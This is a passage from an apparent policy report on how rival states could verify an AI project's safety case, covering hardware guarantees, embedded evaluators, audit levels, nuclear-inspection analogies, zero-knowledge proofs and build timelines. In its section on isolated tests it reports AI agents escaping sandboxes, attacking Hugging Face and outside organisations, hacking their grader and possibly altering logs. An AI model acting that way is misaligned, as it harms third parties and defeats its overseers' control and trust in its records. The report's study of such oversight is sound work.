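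Scher and Thiergart see three advantages in flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). Governments could load new rules later, so they wouldn't have to settle every rule before the hardware existed. The processor could report only that a chip had complied, so nobody would have to show the rival any code. At least one version might fit onto existing chips, which matters for a project that already owns 100,000 of them. Baker and colleagues include FlexHEGs among the devices that could intercept data passing between chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

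No working prototype existed when Ansari reviewed the designs in April 2026. Nobody had measured how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. One security processor is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, but a flaw in it could defeat the whole device. Ansari also considers a cheaper alternative, adapting the counters already in chips such as the H100, but judges it the weakest option against a determined cheat because manufacturers designed those counters for debugging.

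For two rival states, the harder problem is who makes the processor. Supporters of the processor hope that publishing its design, as projects such as OpenTitan already do for security chips, would let both governments see how it works. The governments would still need to know that the finished chip matched the design. Baker and colleagues list checking this by comparing a scan of the chip with its design as one of the problems still to solve.

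Cankaya recommends giving up on making chips that both rivals trust, partly because a scan could miss a backdoor in the silicon. Cankaya credits nuclear arms-control researchers with jointly trusted chips, but those were extremely simple. A FlexHEG processor would have to read memory, handle fast traffic and accept new rules. The flexibility its supporters value is therefore one reason a rival would find it hard to trust.

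Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and think states could verify rules about data centre computing after a few years of serious effort, using narrow-purpose devices in the data centres and one jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. This is less ambitious than putting a trusted processor beside every chip, but rivals would still have to agree to trust some of the same hardware. Cankaya proposes that each government bring its own devices and check the other's, which avoids that requirement for network traffic. Applying this to FlexHEG might mean putting two processors, one from each government, beside each of the project's 100,000 chips, so that each government could stop the other's chips from working.

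If a device can stop a chip, a rival that finds a way to trigger it could shut the chip down. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. Governments that can't agree on such a device can still switch off the chips they can't verify, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort. A power meter is enough to confirm that the chips are off, but switching them off also stops any legitimate work they were doing for the project.

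## Evaluators and inspectors with access to code and logs

A power meter can show that the hypothetical project's chips are busy, and re-running a recorded job can show that it gives the recorded result. But someone has to read internal documents and talk to the staff to find out why a job is missing from the records, or whether the officials who approved a training run had read the dissent report.

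Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, gives two examples: whether a company's monitors cover every deployment, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. The first is close to claim 4. Signed proofs can show that particular outputs passed through the safeguards, but an inspector who reads the code that starts each service might notice a service that nobody connected to the monitor.

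People can also notice problems that nobody thought of when drafting the agreement. An alarm on a cable goes off only for the kind of traffic its designers chose, but an inspector might see that a week is missing from a log, or that an engineer's description of the monitor doesn't match the manual, and ask why.

### From source code to a running program

Reading the code doesn't prove that the project ran it. Programmers write the source code, a build tool turns it into a program, a configuration file sets the program's options, and a scheduler starts it on particular chips. The project can change something at every step. Suppose the source code sends every output to the monitor unless a setting is off. An inspector could read all the code and find no fault, even though the configuration file for one group of 1,000 chips turns that setting off.

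The inspector could arrive unannounced, choose machines at random, and compare the program loaded on each one with a program built from the inspected code. With a day's warning, the project could load the declared program on every machine and change it back afterwards. As with segments of a training run, a random sample of 300 machines would probably be enough to expose a change on 1% of them. The inspector would have to read each machine's memory directly, because a machine that had been tampered with could return the expected hash. The result would hold only for the hour of the visit, and the inspector would depend on logs for the rest of the year.

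### Tests that were supposed to be isolated

Claim 5 is that the project's tests run without internet access. In 2026, at least two leading developers wrongly believed this about some of their own tests.

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. Before then, OpenAI could have declared in good faith that its agents were contained.

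Anthropic made a similar mistake. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models taking supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's discovery. Three models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, the earliest of which took place in April, about three months before the disclosure.

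OpenAI's isolation failed again on 20 September, this time because of the flaw in its DNS configuration. The company reported the problem within five days, much faster than in July.

These accounts contain no evidence that either company wanted its models to get out. A rival that treated every departure from a safety case as cheating would have accused two American developers within one summer. But a state that wanted to attack a foreign company could run the attack as a "test" and afterwards blame a configuration error. The rival would need evidence of what the staff intended, such as the instructions they gave the model and the messages they sent when the first alerts came in.

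According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes investigating an incident by examining transcripts of what the agents did, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. The transcripts are weak evidence on their own because they come from the system under investigation. A developer that believes an environment is sealed has little reason to record what leaves it. In the July incident, the agents tried to hack into the grader that scored them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), so they might also alter logs within their reach. Records held by someone else, such as the victim's own logs or hashes of the traffic taken at the cable, don't have this weakness.

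Inspectors also have far more material than a few people can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. Spending one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files would have taken the three of them about 49 eight-hour days. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An inspector from a rival state would face a further difficulty if the developer under inspection owned the best models for reading the logs.

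### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he wrote his September 2026 essay because of two things, the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its own successors. The first step of his plan is for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a later passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he writes that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, which is almost exactly what adherence means.

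Apollo argues for placing evaluators inside the developer because outsiders have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, and such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Amodei committed Anthropic at once to adopting evaluators with employee-level access. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised his company would do the same.

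Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements.

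| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal systems, much as the company's risk teams do | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
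| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything further that OpenAI declines to show |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Redactions, and special rules for what employees say | Redactions, and no results about models used only internally |

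Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce plans to report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it hopes for broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

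Some of these limits would severely hinder a rival state trying to verify the safety case. The hypothetical project uses its model only internally, so under Transluce's terms the evaluators could publish nothing about it. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, but a rival state's inspectors would need to see the project's, because a safety case of the kind Scher and Thiergart describe would declare the architecture and nobody can re-run training without it.

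Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes an approach close to checking a safety case, in which evaluators build each assessment around the developer's own claims and try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims: (1) training did not reward models for subverting their developers, (2) strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, (3) models have not attempted it during internal use, and (4) monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Claim 3 covers all internal use so far. A single unrecorded case can make either this claim or claim 4 false.

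Who pays the evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. More than 100 researchers signed a letter in September asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. Two governments would have the same dispute, since each would suspect an evaluator paid by the other.

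All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end or narrow them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five elements of American legislation on frontier AI.

### Four levels of assurance

How much to rely on an evaluator's report depends on what the evaluator saw and what it took on trust. In January 2026, before the incidents of that summer, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed four levels of assurance to make this explicit.

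| Level | Length | Main access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through its ordinary interface, with safeguards on and off, and some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, compute records, safety cases and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and undisclosed training runs |
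| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, detailed logs, and authority to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or hardware, or by several parties together |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all systems, inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware itself | Evasion techniques unknown even to well-funded designers |

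At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word. They would typically conclude that they found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability in three weeks. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare the release checklists with what employees say happened, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues expect this to reveal carelessness and selective reporting of test results. They also expect level 2 auditors to verify most or all of a safety case.

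Level 2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors and that the areas they sampled are representative, and the rival can't assume either about a state. Even at level 3, a very sceptical party would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. Brundage and colleagues therefore define level 4 with treaties in mind, and mention verifying cooperation between the United States and China on safety standards as a possible use. They considered level 4 infeasible when they wrote.

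At level 4, several independently selected teams would inspect the developer without sharing equipment or information sources, so deceiving or bribing one team would not spoil the result. They would take some hardware apart to look for tampering, and other specialists would attack the verification system. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that level 3 or 4 would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit.

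The arrangements of late 2026 don't fit neatly into these levels. Transluce's pilot is as short as a level 1 audit, but it includes transcripts and safety case documents that belong to level 2. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go further in most respects, but it falls short of level 3 because a level 3 auditor could examine any system, and METR can't examine the architecture.

### Powers that a company can't refuse

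Some regulators already have a legal right to the kind of access that embedded evaluators have to negotiate. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI services require providers to cooperate with inspections by explaining the source, size and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, and by giving inspectors technical support.

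The European rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, so an American developer might already have to show its code to a foreign authority. The company would accept this to keep its European customers, but a state project that sells nothing has no such reason. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, and the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public in China. The hypothetical project, a state laboratory that uses its model for internal research, could fall outside both, so the rival would have to obtain a right of access in the agreement itself.

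### When the inspector works for a rival

Evaluators from METR or Transluce have signed contracts, and the companies mainly control what the evaluators publish. A foreign inspector reports to their own government, and the project can't redact what the inspector has already seen. The project would therefore want to restrict what the inspector sees, which would hamper the inspection much more than restricting publication would.

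The weights are fairly safe from an inspector without electronic devices, since nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. Ideas are harder to protect. An improvement in training that took the project a year of experiments to find might fit into two sentences, and an inspector competent enough to understand the code will probably recognise it. Choosing less competent inspectors would protect the secret but make the inspection nearly useless. Using neutral or isolated inspectors, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, would reduce the risk, though neutral experts on frontier training may be hard to find.

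Inspection could also create new security risks. An inspector who checks whether every output passes the safeguards learns where the safeguards are weak, and one who checks how the weights are isolated learns how to steal them. A rival country's intelligence service would value that information even if the developer were following its safety case.

Nuclear inspectors have some experience with such conflicts. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares its nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare its accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The Additional Protocol, which the agency introduced in 1997 and many states have accepted, lets inspectors visit more locations, usually on 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already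 on the site. It also allows "managed access", which means a state can cover equipment or limit where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still resolve their question.

In a data centre, managed access might mean that the inspector picks a file and a project technician opens it on a screen in a guarded room. The inspector leaves with only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the monitor runs on every service. A notice period of 24 hours might be too long, because the project could replace its software in minutes, whereas moving a uranium plant in a day is nearly impossible. It would be safer to have inspectors live on site, or to let them freeze a random group of machines as soon as they announce a visit.

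States can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its permission for several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, over the agency's protests. OpenAI has a milder version of this power, since it must approve the Transluce staff who work on site. This power protects against spies, but a state can also use it to keep out the inspectors most likely to find violations.

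The International Atomic Energy Agency's greatest failure was in Iraq. Its inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s without finding a violation, but after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. That discovery was a main reason for the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could similarly confirm every record of the hypothetical project's declared chips and still miss undeclared work.

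AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material in at least two respects. First, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can check whether any is missing from a store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States and China as nuclear-weapon states, and the agency inspects only the civilian facilities they have offered. Neither country has ever given the agency the kind of access to its weapons laboratories that inspecting a secret AI project would require. American and Russian inspectors did visit each other's missile bases, but only to count missiles, which reveals much less than reading code.

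### Interviews and whistleblowers

Talking to staff can reveal a violation without exposing any code. The inspector could pick 20 engineers at random from the payroll and ask each one separately what happens when the monitor goes down. Honest answers will differ in small ways but should agree on whether the work stops. A project that is hiding a violation has to prepare everyone who might be asked, which increases the number of people who know about it.

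Anyone who knows about a violation might also report it unasked. If each person has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report is about 99% with 500 people but only about 18% with 20. The real figures could be much lower, because these people work for the same government and fear the same punishment, so their decisions aren't independent.

Even at a private company, informal contact with outsiders can be difficult. According to HeadTopics, OpenAI employees whom the company hasn't approved in advance can approach Apollo's assessors, but the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. An employee could hardly use that route to report a violation in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may say when OpenAI declined to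 confirm something.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an inspector who relied on interviews would have to allow for such fear.

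Brundage and colleagues propose bounties at level 4 for people who reveal undeclared compute or theft. A reward might persuade a company's employee, but someone in a state project risks prison. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it in 1986. The world learned more about the Israeli weapons programme from his account than from any inspection, and Israel sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

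An agreement could give staff the right to speak to inspectors without an official present, but that wouldn't protect them after the inspectors left. In 2002 the United Nations Security Council went further and gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis abroad and to help their families leave with them. Iraq accepted this under the threat of invasion. A nuclear-armed state that considered its AI researchers a strategic asset would be very unlikely to let a rival fly them out with their families.

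## How much detail each claim requires

Some of the hypothetical project's six claims need far more detail than others. A state might let a rival install a power meter even if it would never let the rival fly the state's researchers abroad, but how much the rival would learn from the meter depends on the claim.

A goal such as "develop AI safely" can be checked only after someone turns it into a statement that evidence could contradict. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". Amodo's examples are that a group of chips is doing only inference, that the model running on them passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Each claim needs more detail than the one before. Power readings could provide much of the evidence for the claim about inference. To identify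 the model, a verifier needs a record of its outputs to compare with the tested weights. A precise claim about training has to name the code and data.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors presumably fall under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and power meters and network taps under infrastructure. The approach doesn't determine how much detail a check needs. An inspector can count chips or read source code, and a network tap, although it is infrastructure, records traffic that contains the model's answers.

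### The six claims at each level

The table considers each level of information separately. "Refute" means the information could expose a violation, but finding none would prove little. "Support" means the information could expose a violation, and finding none would be a reason to believe at least part of the claim.

| Claim | Chip-level | Workload-level | Code-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared code and data, without the excluded datasets | Refute | Support | Support |
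| 2. Declared tests on the named checkpoint, with the stated results | Not address | Support | Refute |
| 3. Only that checkpoint, only for internal research | Refute | Support for the checkpoint, refute for the purpose | Refute |
| 4. Every output passes the safeguards | Refute | Support | Refute |
| 5. Weights stay in place, and tests run offline | Support | Support | Refute |
| 6. No other frontier training | Support | Refute | Not address |

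For claim 1, power readings could show that the chips did far too little work for the declared run, but they can't show which data the project used, because training on virus protocols uses the same electricity as training on harmless text. A search of the declared data can show that it doesn't contain the excluded datasets. To show that the project trained on the declared data, someone has to rerun recorded segments of the training.

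The tests in claim 2 use too few chips for a whole data centre's power readings to show whether they took place. A record of the questions, answers and scores, tied to the checkpoint's hash, would show this. The test program might reveal a different problem, such as a scoring rule that skips the most dangerous questions.

Chip locations could refute claim 3 if some of the chips were on an air base. Recorded answers can support the part about the checkpoint. They can refute the part about internal research but can't support it, because an intelligence officer and a researcher may send the same request. The configuration files could also reveal the project if they named a second checkpoint.

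Chip use can provide evidence about claim 4. If the monitors ran on separate chips, they should need about 8,000, based on OpenAI's estimate of the compute monitoring requires. If only 2,000 were ever busy, the monitors probably weren't checking everything. A signed decision for each recorded output would be evidence that the monitors checked those outputs, and the code might reveal a way to bypass the monitor.

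Chip-level information is most useful for claims 5 and 6, which concern quantities. If a cable carries nothing during a test, that supports the claim that the test ran offline, and a cable that carries a few megabytes a day can't move a terabyte of weights in any useful time. Records of what the traffic contained strengthen the evidence for claim 5, and inspecting the code could reveal a script that uploads the weights. For claim 6, the number of chips and their energy use limit how much training could have happened. Workload records might expose a second run, but the declared project's code wouldn't reveal a project that uses other code.

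Workload-level information supports more of the claims than the other two levels do, but it is rarely enough by itself. For example, repeating a training segment also requires the code and weights, and proofs for recorded outputs can support a claim about every output only if someone has independently counted the outputs.

### What a check reads and what the rival learns

A check can use far more information than it reveals to the rival. An article in Lawfare describes the general idea, in which one government runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. Amodo similarly proposes withholding the weights, the training and customer data, and the test questions while outsiders check a few narrow claims.

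| Check | What it reads | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count the chips | Racks and serial numbers | How many chips there are, and where |
| Power meter | Electricity use | When the chips are busy |
| Repeating a training segment in a secure room | Code, data and two checkpoints | Pass or fail |
| Safety test in an enclave | Weights, questions and test program | A score |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Weights, request and answer | Whether the committed model produced the answer |
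| Inspectors read the source code | Source code | Whatever they understand and remember |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The weights would take up 400 gigabytes at one byte each, but the person checking a request of 1,024 tokens downloads only a 6.5-megabyte commitment and a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes about 17 seconds to check. The proof is thousands of times longer than the text it covers, but it is designed to reveal nothing about the weights.

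On one H100 chip, FlashProve can prove about 110 Maverick tokens a second, so 2,048 tokens would take about 19 seconds. The system Cankaya cites needed 803 seconds for that many tokens on a smaller model, although Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. If the hypothetical project's model were similar to Maverick, about 25 chips could prove all 120,000 of the 2,000-token answers that leave the project each day. Proving everything its 40,000 inference chips generate would take about 2.9 million chips, because FlashProve uses about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference.

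The developers of FlashProve used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol hides what it should and accepts only valid claims. But according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that their paper, the protocol they checked and the working code all match. Someone has to compare the three by hand, and two rival states would each want to do that themselves.

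Proving compliance without revealing secrets also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for a centre at Tsinghua University, Dong says that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

Chip-level information can be the more sensitive kind, even though collecting it doesn't involve any code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. When the project passes a check on its training data, the rival learns only that it passed, but a chip count would let the rival estimate how large a model the project could train next year, and the addresses of its data centres would be useful in a war. The two governments could protect some of these facts in the same way as code,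 for example by having a sealed machine report that a run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations without giving the exact number.

A rival that is shown less has to rely more on the machine that does the checking. Inspectors who count chips can see them, but if a sealed room only reports "passed", the rival has to trust the hardware, the software and the guards. Sending people into the building doesn't remove this dependence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

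### Tying the code to the chips

Suppose the project shows the rival its training code, and the power meters show that 100,000 chips were busy for 90 days. The code could be exactly as declared and the readings accurate even if the chips were running something else, because the readings indicate only roughly how much computing the chips did. Committing to the files and repeating some training segments links the code to the work the chips did.

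The rival can also use the repeats to interpret the power readings. The declared run had 100,000 segments, which would fill the 90 days at 78 seconds each. Suppose every segment the rival repeats gives the right result, but each would take the original cluster only 60 seconds. The declared training then accounts for only 69 days, and the other 21 days, or 50 million chip-hours, could have gone to a second run. The rival could not detect this from the repeats alone, because the results match, or from the power readings alone, because the chips were busy for as long as the project said.

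Baker and colleagues envisage using power meters in this way. A trusted cluster confirms that the declared jobs are reproducible, and the verifier then checks that their compute adds up to the total the sensors indicate. The project could try to defeat the comparison by declaring a slow version of its program and running a faster one that gives the same result. The repeats in the secure room would then take the full 78 seconds. Baker and colleagues therefore list as an unsolved research problem how to work out the best efficiency a job could reach on a given cluster and how much power it would then draw. Until someone solves it, an honest project with badly optimised code may look as if it is hiding something.

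A tap on the network cables can supply both kinds of evidence, because it records what passed through and when. Cankaya and colleagues designed their recorder to check declared uses and to look for hidden ones in known data centres.

### Coarse limits or detailed records

Researchers disagree about how much of this detail an agreement needs. In the working draft of his system, Cankaya expects that totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the split between training and inference, won't be enough to stop covert development or use. He wants tamper-proof evidence of individual workloads, preferably their inputs and outputs token by token. For workloads that differ slightly but produce the same text, he suggests adding fingerprints of the model's internal activity.

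His point holds for the six claims. The project would use almost the same number of operations whether it included the virus protocols in its training data or excluded them. If 45% of its chips were training models and 40% were answering requests, those figures would not show whether a monitor checked the answers. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the verification work is the same for any rule, because a verifier has to identify the models, data and code before it can test them.

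Other proposals start with coarse limits, such as the cap on the scale of training that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a limit on training compute would be the most straightforward to verify, because data centres and their power sources are visible and an agreement could require logs of their use. Chips that can prove how they were used without revealing the training process would be a further step. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe coarse checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these checks in about a year, and the checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

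The article in War on the Rocks draws on the history of nuclear test bans. In 1963 negotiators failed to agree on a ban on all tests, so they signed a treaty that left out underground tests because those needed intrusive verification. Both superpowers went on testing underground. A limit on training compute could have a similar effect if developers moved their efforts to whatever the limit didn't cover, such as using more compute on each answer.

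Coarse limits also depend on finding the large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that only one analysis supports the claim that outsiders can detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites may be detectable too, but researchers have hardly studied how well a state could conceal a site.

Even a coarse rule can require a detailed check. Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. The project trains a model with 6 × 10²³ operations in one data centre, sends the weights to the other, and trains it there with another 6 × 10²³. Each data centre's meter shows a run below the limit, but the model's training has used 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in total. To detect this, the rival has to know that the second run started from the first run's weights, which requires a hash of the starting checkpoint and a repeat of the second run's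 first few steps. Chip-level information is therefore enough to check a data centre's total but not a model's.

This helps explain why people disagree about which rule would be easier to verify. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) compares limits on training with a stricter, inference-only rule, under which monitored chips may only run permitted models. A verifier could check the stricter rule by repeating samples of the inference and accounting for any undeclared computing, and the rule could support a worldwide pause in training. Limits on the amount of training would let some training continue, but Lui considers them arguably more technically demanding. Interest in the inference-only rule seems to be growing among researchers, but Lui warns against relying on it alone.

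Checking compliance with the inference-only rule requires little information about training because the rule forbids training. But the hypothetical project could keep using its finished model, and the rival couldn't tell from compliance whether claim 1 was true of that model. The safety case would need separate evidence of how the project had trained and tested each permitted model.

### How the safety argument changes the answer

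A safety case that relies on a model being small needs the least detail. Suppose a laboratory says it owns only 50 chips and argues that its models are harmless because it has never used more than 10²⁴ operations to train one. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching that limit would take about 19 months of uninterrupted training. An inspector could confirm most of this by counting chips. But the laboratory might have started from a larger project's weights, or trained its small model on a larger model's answers, so the rival would still want to know where the weights and data came from.

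The hypothetical project can't use this argument because it has a frontier model. Instead, it cites poor test scores as evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Checking this claim requires access to the full weights, the questions and the answers, although the rival may learn only the scores.

The amount of detail an argument from safeguards requires depends on the safeguard. If the case relies on a monitor that reads every answer, the rival needs evidence about every answer for as long as the model runs. If it relies on isolating the model from everything outside the room, the rival can get much of the evidence by checking that no data passes through the cables and that the door is guarded, without seeing anything the model wrote. A project that wanted to protect its secrets would have reason to rely on isolation where it could, though an isolated model is less useful.

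Arguments about a model's trained dispositions need the most detail. Suppose the project claimed that its model wouldn't deceive its users even if it had the chance, because nothing in its training had rewarded deception. To check the part about training, the rival would need the grader, the training data and all the model's attempts from the whole run, because a sample could miss the few hundred that mattered. Power readings would be almost useless. The rival would then have to judge whether such training produces an honest model, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers today's methods for studying models' inner workings inadequate to verify them reliably to another party. Even with full access to the code, data and weights, the rival might confirm how the project trained its model and still not know whether the model would deceive anyone.

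## How long the mechanisms would take to build

If the hypothetical project and its rival signed an agreement tomorrow, inspectors could start counting chips almost at once, but the network taps, the auditing room and the data centre that both governments trust would still have to be built. Published estimates of how long it would take to build such equipment range from weeks to about eight years, largely because they use different start and end points.

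| Source | Estimate | Assumptions | What "ready" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | 1–3 years to add secure processors and enclosures to existing chips | Political will like that in the US after 9/11 | Designed and in place |
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | 2–5 years for new chips with stronger security | The same | The new chips have largely replaced the old ones |
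| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Under 2 years for one version of FlexHEG | The same | Designed and tested, but not yet fitted |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Staff-based checks soonest, technical ones only after substantial research | Funding, pilots and adversarial testing | States can be confident in the result |
| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Some agreements today, rules on data-centre computing within about five years | Serious effort throughout | States can check each other's compliance |
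| Ansari, April 2026 | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Leading chip firms do the work | In widespread use |
| Cankaya, 2026 | Weeks or months | Parts already on sale, and guards on site | Installed |

All of these estimates are judgements rather than measurements. Scher and Thiergart call their figures quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. They also assume that governments could easily find the thousands of people needed for the work. Their estimates run from when governments begin serious work, so the two years since publication hardly count towards them.

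Ansari took his figure from a 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, which Scher and Thiergart also cite for many of their chip mechanisms. Even so, Ansari's total for new chips is five and a half to eight years, while Scher and Thiergart's is two to five. Much of the gap may be because Scher and Thiergart assume an emergency, in which governments would presumably replace old chips faster.

Harack and colleagues find that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, which a safety case would need, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The agreements they find verifiable with existing hardware include those to pool resources for a common goal and, within political limits, to share chips or knowledge of AI risks.

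Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a target for deployment. He wants governments to be able to install the system that quickly, so he rules out unproven technology and anything that needs new AI chips. The target doesn't include the time needed to finish the design, which he expects critics to attack on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

### Estimates for particular checks

Scher and Thiergart also give a range for each mechanism.

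| Mechanism | Years | Claims it would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Under 1 | 6 |
| Joint monitoring of doors and perimeter | Under 2 | 5 and 6 |
| Comparing power use with inspected workloads | Under 2 | 6 |
| Inspectors reading code | 1–2 | 1 to 5 |
| Slow links between groups of chips | 1–2 | 6 |
| Signed record linking the tested model to the one in use | 1–3 | 2 and 3 |
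| Safety tests in enclaves | 1–4 | 2 |
| Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 | 1 to 4 |
| Data centre that both states trust | 1–6 | 1 to 4 |

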